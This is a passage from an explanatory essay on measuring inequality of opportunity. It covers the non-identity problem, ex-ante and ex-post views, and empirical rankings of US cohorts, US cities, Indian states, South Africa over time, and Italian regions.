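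The comparative complaint is harder to make about the distant past. Suppose a country kept an unfair school system that it should have abolished in 1950. Had it abolished the system, people would have met different partners and had children at different times, so by Parfit's reasoning most young adults of 2026 would never have existed. They can't complain that the old system left them worse off than they would have been without it. They can still compare their chances with those of other people alive now and ask the government for better ones.

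### Was the 40% ever her chance?

The comparative complaint requires the 40% and the 90% to be chances that individual people have, though it doesn't require an earlier self. If these figures are only statistics, the woman can say that people with poor parents tend to earn less, but not that she herself has worse chances than the man.

Essential features can make this problem worse. In the earlier example, half the people with poor parents had a 10% chance of $2 and the other half had a 70% chance, depending on where they grew up. Suppose instead that employers cause this difference by discriminating against one of two clans, and that surveys don't record clan.

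In the example of city and countryside, 40% could have been the right figure for everyone at one time, if chance decided after birth which families moved. There is no such time in the clan example. If clan depends on ancestry, and no one could have had different biological parents, a member of the disadvantaged clan had a 10% chance from the moment she existed. Employers could have treated her clan better, but she couldn't have belonged to the other one.

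So she never had the average 40% chance, and using that figure understates her complaint. It also overstates the complaint of people in the other clan, whose real chance of $2 is much closer to the 90% that people with rich parents have.

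## What does the criterion show when applied to real societies?

If a survey doesn't record clan, economists can't see from it that half of a type has a 10% chance and the other half a 70% chance. Those who apply the ex-ante view to real societies have to accept this risk and treat the distributions they find as prospects. Ferreira and Brunori report that researchers have measured inequality of opportunity in at least 72 countries, which contain about two thirds of the world's population. Most of this research measures only how unequal opportunities are. A few studies also measure how good people's prospects are, so they can be used to rank whole societies.

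### Americans born between the 1940s and the 1980s

Wienand and colleagues used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968. They defined types by what parents earned during the child's youth, giving most weight to the years around the child's 15th birthday. The outcome was the child's own family income, averaged over ages 30 to 40. In both generations, income means the combined labour earnings of the household head and any spouse living there.

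The intergenerational elasticity is roughly the percentage by which children's incomes rise when their parents' incomes rise by 1%. Estimates of it rose from 0.20 for people born in the 1940s to 0.26 for the 1950s, 0.38 for the 1960s and 0.44 for the 1980s. People whose parents earned twice as much therefore typically earned about 15% more if born in the 1940s and 36% more if born in the 1980s.

These estimates are easy to use in the welfare formula. With logarithmic utility, a type's expected utility is the average logarithm of its members' incomes, and the equation used to estimate the elasticity predicts this average for each level of parental income.

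Wienand and colleagues show how much a ranking depends on θ by calculating a range of possible ranks for each cohort. They count how many other cohorts are better than it at every value of θ and how many are worse at every value. The rest could rank above or below it. For example, only the 1940s cohort is always better than the 1950s cohort, and only the 1980s cohort is always worse, so the 1950s cohort could rank anywhere from second to fourth.

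| Born in | Rank at θ = 0 | Possible ranks | Rank at θ = 0, adjusted for household size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1950s | 4 | 2–4 | 5 |
| 1960s | 3 | 3–4 | 2 |
| 1970s | 2 | 2–3 | 1 |
| 1980s | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The possible ranks are the same whether θ is limited to values from 0 to 2 or can take any value. The 1940s cohort is always best and the 1980s cohort always worst. The 1970s cohort always ranks above the 1960s cohort, but the position of the 1950s cohort depends on θ. Its average expected utility is almost the same as that of the 1960s cohort, so a planner with a low θ slightly prefers the 1960s cohort even though mobility had fallen sharply, while a planner with a higher θ prefers the 1950s cohort.

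I would be tempted to trust the top and bottom of this ranking, but they are less secure than they look.

 

The survey samples are small, and average utility hardly differs between cohorts. Once Wienand and colleagues allow for sampling error, any cohort could have any rank at θ = 0, but the 1980s cohort still ranks last at θ = 2.

Household size matters even more. Later cohorts live in smaller households, so each family's earnings support fewer people. When Wienand and colleagues divide family income by the square root of household size, the 1940s cohort falls from first to fourth at θ = 0 and the 1980s cohort rises from last to third. The ranking therefore depends partly on whether we think a person living alone on $40,000 is worse off than a couple sharing $50,000.

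Another problem is that the oldest cohort's parental incomes were recorded long after the child's adolescence, because the survey began in 1968, when people born in 1940 were already 28. The ranking is similar when types are defined as fifths of the parental income distribution, which is reassuring if parents tended to stay in the same fifth as they aged.

### Which American cities offer the best prospects?

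Wienand and colleagues also compared the 50 largest commuting zones, local areas defined by where people live and work. They used summary statistics from the tax records of people born between 1980 and 1985. The five types were the fifths of the national parental income distribution, and the outcome was family income at ages 26 to 32.

| Commuting zone | Rank at θ = 0 | Possible ranks, θ from 0 to 2 | Possible ranks, any θ |
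|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City | 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Bridgeport | 7 | 7–8 | 7–24 |
| Milwaukee | 9 | 9–21 | 9–38 |
| San Diego | 28 | 18–28 | 3–28 |
| Los Angeles | 39 | 29–39 | 6–39 |
| New Orleans | 50 | 50 | 41–50 |

Los Angeles ranks far below Bridgeport at θ = 0 because its average expected utility is lower. But children of poorer parents do relatively well in Los Angeles, so its welfare falls less as θ rises, and a planner who cares only about the worst-off type ranks it above Bridgeport.

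This reversal happens only when θ is above 2, which is a fairly strong aversion to inequality of opportunity. With logarithmic utility, θ = 2 means that a small gain in expected utility counts four times as much for someone whose type typically earns half as much. Other reversals happen at lower values of θ. For example, San Diego starts 19 places behind Milwaukee but overtakes it before θ reaches 2.

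Across the 50 zones, the average range covers 5.6 ranks for θ from 0 to 2, and 17.6 ranks if θ can take any value. Only Boston, Jacksonville and New Orleans keep the same rank for every θ from 0 to 2, and no zone does for all values of θ. Allowing for sampling error widens the average ranges to 9.6 and 22.7 ranks. Better data could narrow the ranges somewhat, but people who disagree strongly about θ would still disagree about how most zones rank.

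The ranking also ignores local prices, a limitation unrelated to θ. Wienand and colleagues convert children's income ranks into dollars using a single national schedule, but a given income buys less in an expensive city. A ranking based on what people can afford might be quite different.

### What mobility figures leave out

Researchers often use intergenerational mobility as a proxy for equality of opportunity, partly because many surveys record parents' incomes. But the intergenerational income elasticity, a measure of mobility, shows only how steeply children's incomes rise with their parents', not how good anyone's prospects are. A society where everyone is certain to earn $1 would count as perfectly mobile, because parental income makes no difference there.

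The elasticity also does not measure how unequal the parents' incomes were. Suppose it is 0.4 in two countries. In one, rich parents earn twice as much as poor parents, and their children typically earn 32% more. In the other, rich parents earn eight times as much, and their children typically earn 130% more, so prospects are much more unequal. In the American data, parental incomes became more spread out between the 1950s and 1960s cohorts while the elasticity rose, and both changes widened the gaps between types.

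Some researchers compare parents' and children's income ranks instead. This leaves out even more, because the result stays the same if the income gaps between rich and poor children double but nobody changes rank. Within one country at one time, rank-based and income-based measures can still give similar results. Among the 50 largest commuting zones, Wienand and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the rank-based measure and one that uses the logarithm of children's incomes.

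Another common statistic is the average outcome of children whose parents were at a particular point in the income distribution. It measures some people's prospects, but using it implies a choice about θ. Wienand and colleagues point out that a researcher who judges societies by children from the very bottom of the parental distribution implicitly lets θ grow without limit, at least if children's prospects improve steadily with parental income.

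Mobility figures also leave out every circumstance except parental income. Suppose daughters earn half as much as sons, but parental income has no effect on what either earns. The elasticity is zero, yet half the population has much worse prospects. Measuring family income makes this harder to see, because a husband and wife have the same family income however unequal their earnings are.

### Caste, gender and schooling in India

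The ex-ante view can also apply to outcomes with no natural unit. In the 2022 version of their paper, Andreoli and colleagues compared education in six Indian states, using a 2011–2012 survey of more than 100,000 households. They studied adults aged 30 to 40 and sorted their education into six levels, from illiteracy to a university degree.

The analysis first divided each state's population into two groups: low castes, the official categories of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and high castes, everyone else. The high castes had better prospects in every state, so one state passed the geometric test against another if it did better both for its low castes and on the simple average of its two groups. Both comparisons use first-order dominance, so the result doesn't depend on how much more valuable a degree is than a secondary education.

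The test ranked 9 of the 15 pairs of states. Kerala, which has a reputation for good education, had a better average than Andhra Pradesh but didn't rank above it because Kerala's low castes weren't clearly better off. For the same reason, Odisha didn't rank above Rajasthan despite having a better average.

Dividing each caste group into men and women reduced the number of ranked pairs to seven. Maharashtra ranked above West Bengal and Odisha when caste was the only circumstance, but not when gender was added. In Maharashtra, even high-caste women had worse educational prospects than low-caste men, whereas in West Bengal and Odisha high-caste women had the better prospects.

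Kerala still didn't rank above Andhra Pradesh, but for a different reason. It now passed the comparisons involving the worst-off groups but failed the one between the averages of all four groups. Since there are roughly as many women as men, this average should be close to the average of the two castes, and Kerala had passed the comparison based on that average. The result may therefore depend on a narrow margin.

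These comparisons show that a good average can hide poor prospects for a disadvantaged group. They are weaker evidence about Indian schools today, because people aged 30 to 40 in 2012 mostly went to school in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Six versions of the theory in South Africa

Brunori and colleagues tested whether the choice between ex-ante and ex-post views matters in South Africa, where income inequality is among the highest in the world. They used a survey that interviewed the same people up to five times between 2008 and 2017, and measured monthly household income per person after tax. A regression tree divided adults into five types by race and by their fathers' education and occupation. ("Coloured" is the South African term for a mainly mixed-ancestry group.)

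| Type | Share in 2008 | Average income in 2008, rand | Average income in 2017, rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| African or Coloured, father with little education | 54% | 1,510 | 2,164 |
| African, better-educated father in a lower-ranked occupation | 23% | 2,278 | 3,658 |
| Coloured, better-educated father in a lower-ranked occupation | 3% | 3,731 | 4,723 |
| African or Coloured, better-educated father in a higher-ranked occupation | 6% | 4,724 | 8,364 |
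| White, Asian or Indian | 15% | 11,867 | 12,218 |

Under Van de gaer's rule, society improved by 43%, because the worst-off type's average income rose by that much after inflation. The best-off type's average rose by only 3%, but in 2017 it was still more than five times as high as the worst-off type's.

The six versions of equality of opportunity combine two views of compensation with three attitudes to inequality within groups. An evaluator may ignore this inequality, dislike it, or leave the question open. Each version ranks one year above another only if every welfare function it allows gives that ranking. The five rounds of interviews give ten pairs of years to compare.

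| Attitude to inequality within groups | Pairs ranked, ex-ante | Pairs ranked, ex-post |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 9 | 8 |
| Dislike it | 8 | 7 |
| Leave the question open | 4 | 4 |

Whenever any version ranks a pair of years, it ranks the later year as better, so no two versions contradict each other. Leaving open how to treat inequality within a group produces fewer rankings because it allows even welfare functions that favour more of it.

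This agreement is encouraging for anyone who has to advise a government without settling the philosophical dispute. But South Africa was an easy case, because average income in the sample rose by 17%, overall inequality fell, and the poorest type gained a lot. An ordinary prioritarian who ignored types would also have ranked eight of the ten pairs, always in favour of the later year. A harder test would be a period in which the worst-off type gained while average income fell, or in which low-effort and high-effort members of a type fared very differently.

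The figures also don't describe how South Africa as a whole changed, because Brunori and colleagues weighted the data to represent the population first interviewed in 2008. The average age in their samples rose from 39 to 43, and since incomes often rise with age, some of the improvement may reflect people getting older.

### How far apart are ex-ante and ex-post figures?

Checchi and Peragine (2010), in *Inequality of opportunity in Italy*, calculated both kinds of measure from the same 16,392 observations of Italian employees' gross earnings between 1993 and 2000. They grouped employees into five types by the education of their better-educated parent, and measured each person's effort by which tenth of their type's earnings distribution they fell into.

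The ex-ante measure is the inequality that remains when everyone's earnings are replaced with the average for their type. For the ex-post measure, earnings are rescaled so that every tenth has the same average, which leaves only the inequality between people with the same degree of effort. Both measures use the mean logarithmic deviation, an index that is zero when everyone earns the same and depends on proportional differences in earnings.

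| Group | Ex-ante inequality of opportunity | Ex-post inequality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.0151 | 0.0174 |
| North | 0.0155 | 0.0173 |
| Centre-South | 0.0151 | 0.0185 |
| Men, North | 0.0040 | 0.0043 |
| Men, Centre-South | 0.0101 | 0.0099 |
| Women, North | 0.0031 | 0.0032 |
| Women, Centre-South | 0.0073 | 0.0109 |

For Italy as a whole, inequality of opportunity is 12.9% of total earnings inequality by the ex-ante measure and 16.4% by the ex-post measure. (Checchi and Peragine give 14.8% and 19.5%, but they seem to have divided by the inequality due to effort instead of the total.) Which part of the country is more unequal also depends on the measure, though the differences between the regions are small.

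The ex-post and ex-ante measures differ most for women in the Centre-South, for whom the ex-post figure is about 50% higher. In the lowest-earning tenth of each type, women with a graduate parent earned 88% more than women whose parents had no formal education, but in the highest-earning tenth they earned only 19% more. The ex-post measure gives these proportional gaps equal weight, while the ex-ante measure compares averages, which depend more on high earners.

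Among men in the North, the order of the types changes with effort. Men with a graduate parent earned far more on average than men whose parents had no formal education, but in the lowest-earning tenth of each group, those with a graduate parent earned less (€7,892 compared with €10,166). Crossings like this make the two views conflict. This one may be due to chance, because the sample included only 123 northern men with a graduate parent, or about 12 in each tenth. Small samples are a particular problem for the ex-post measure because it compares the averages of many small groups.

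The choice of circumstances affects the results more than the choice of measure. Checchi and Peragine name parental education as their only circumstance, but their combined figures for men and women also seem to include the earnings gap between the sexes. The ex-ante figure for Italy would be about 0.006 instead of 0.015 if it were calculated from average earnings by parental education alone.

Both measures also leave out people without jobs. Only 31.5% of women aged 20 to 60 in the Centre-South were employed, compared with 55.6% in the North. If women who expected to face discrimination stayed out of work, the study underestimates inequality of opportunity where it may have been worst.

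The choice between Van de gaer's and Roemer's rules matters less in more recent British data. Ferreira and Brunori used 2009 data to compare people whose mothers had at most a primary education with people whose mothers had more. The first group had lower incomes at every rank except the very lowest, so the two rules would give Britain almost the same score.
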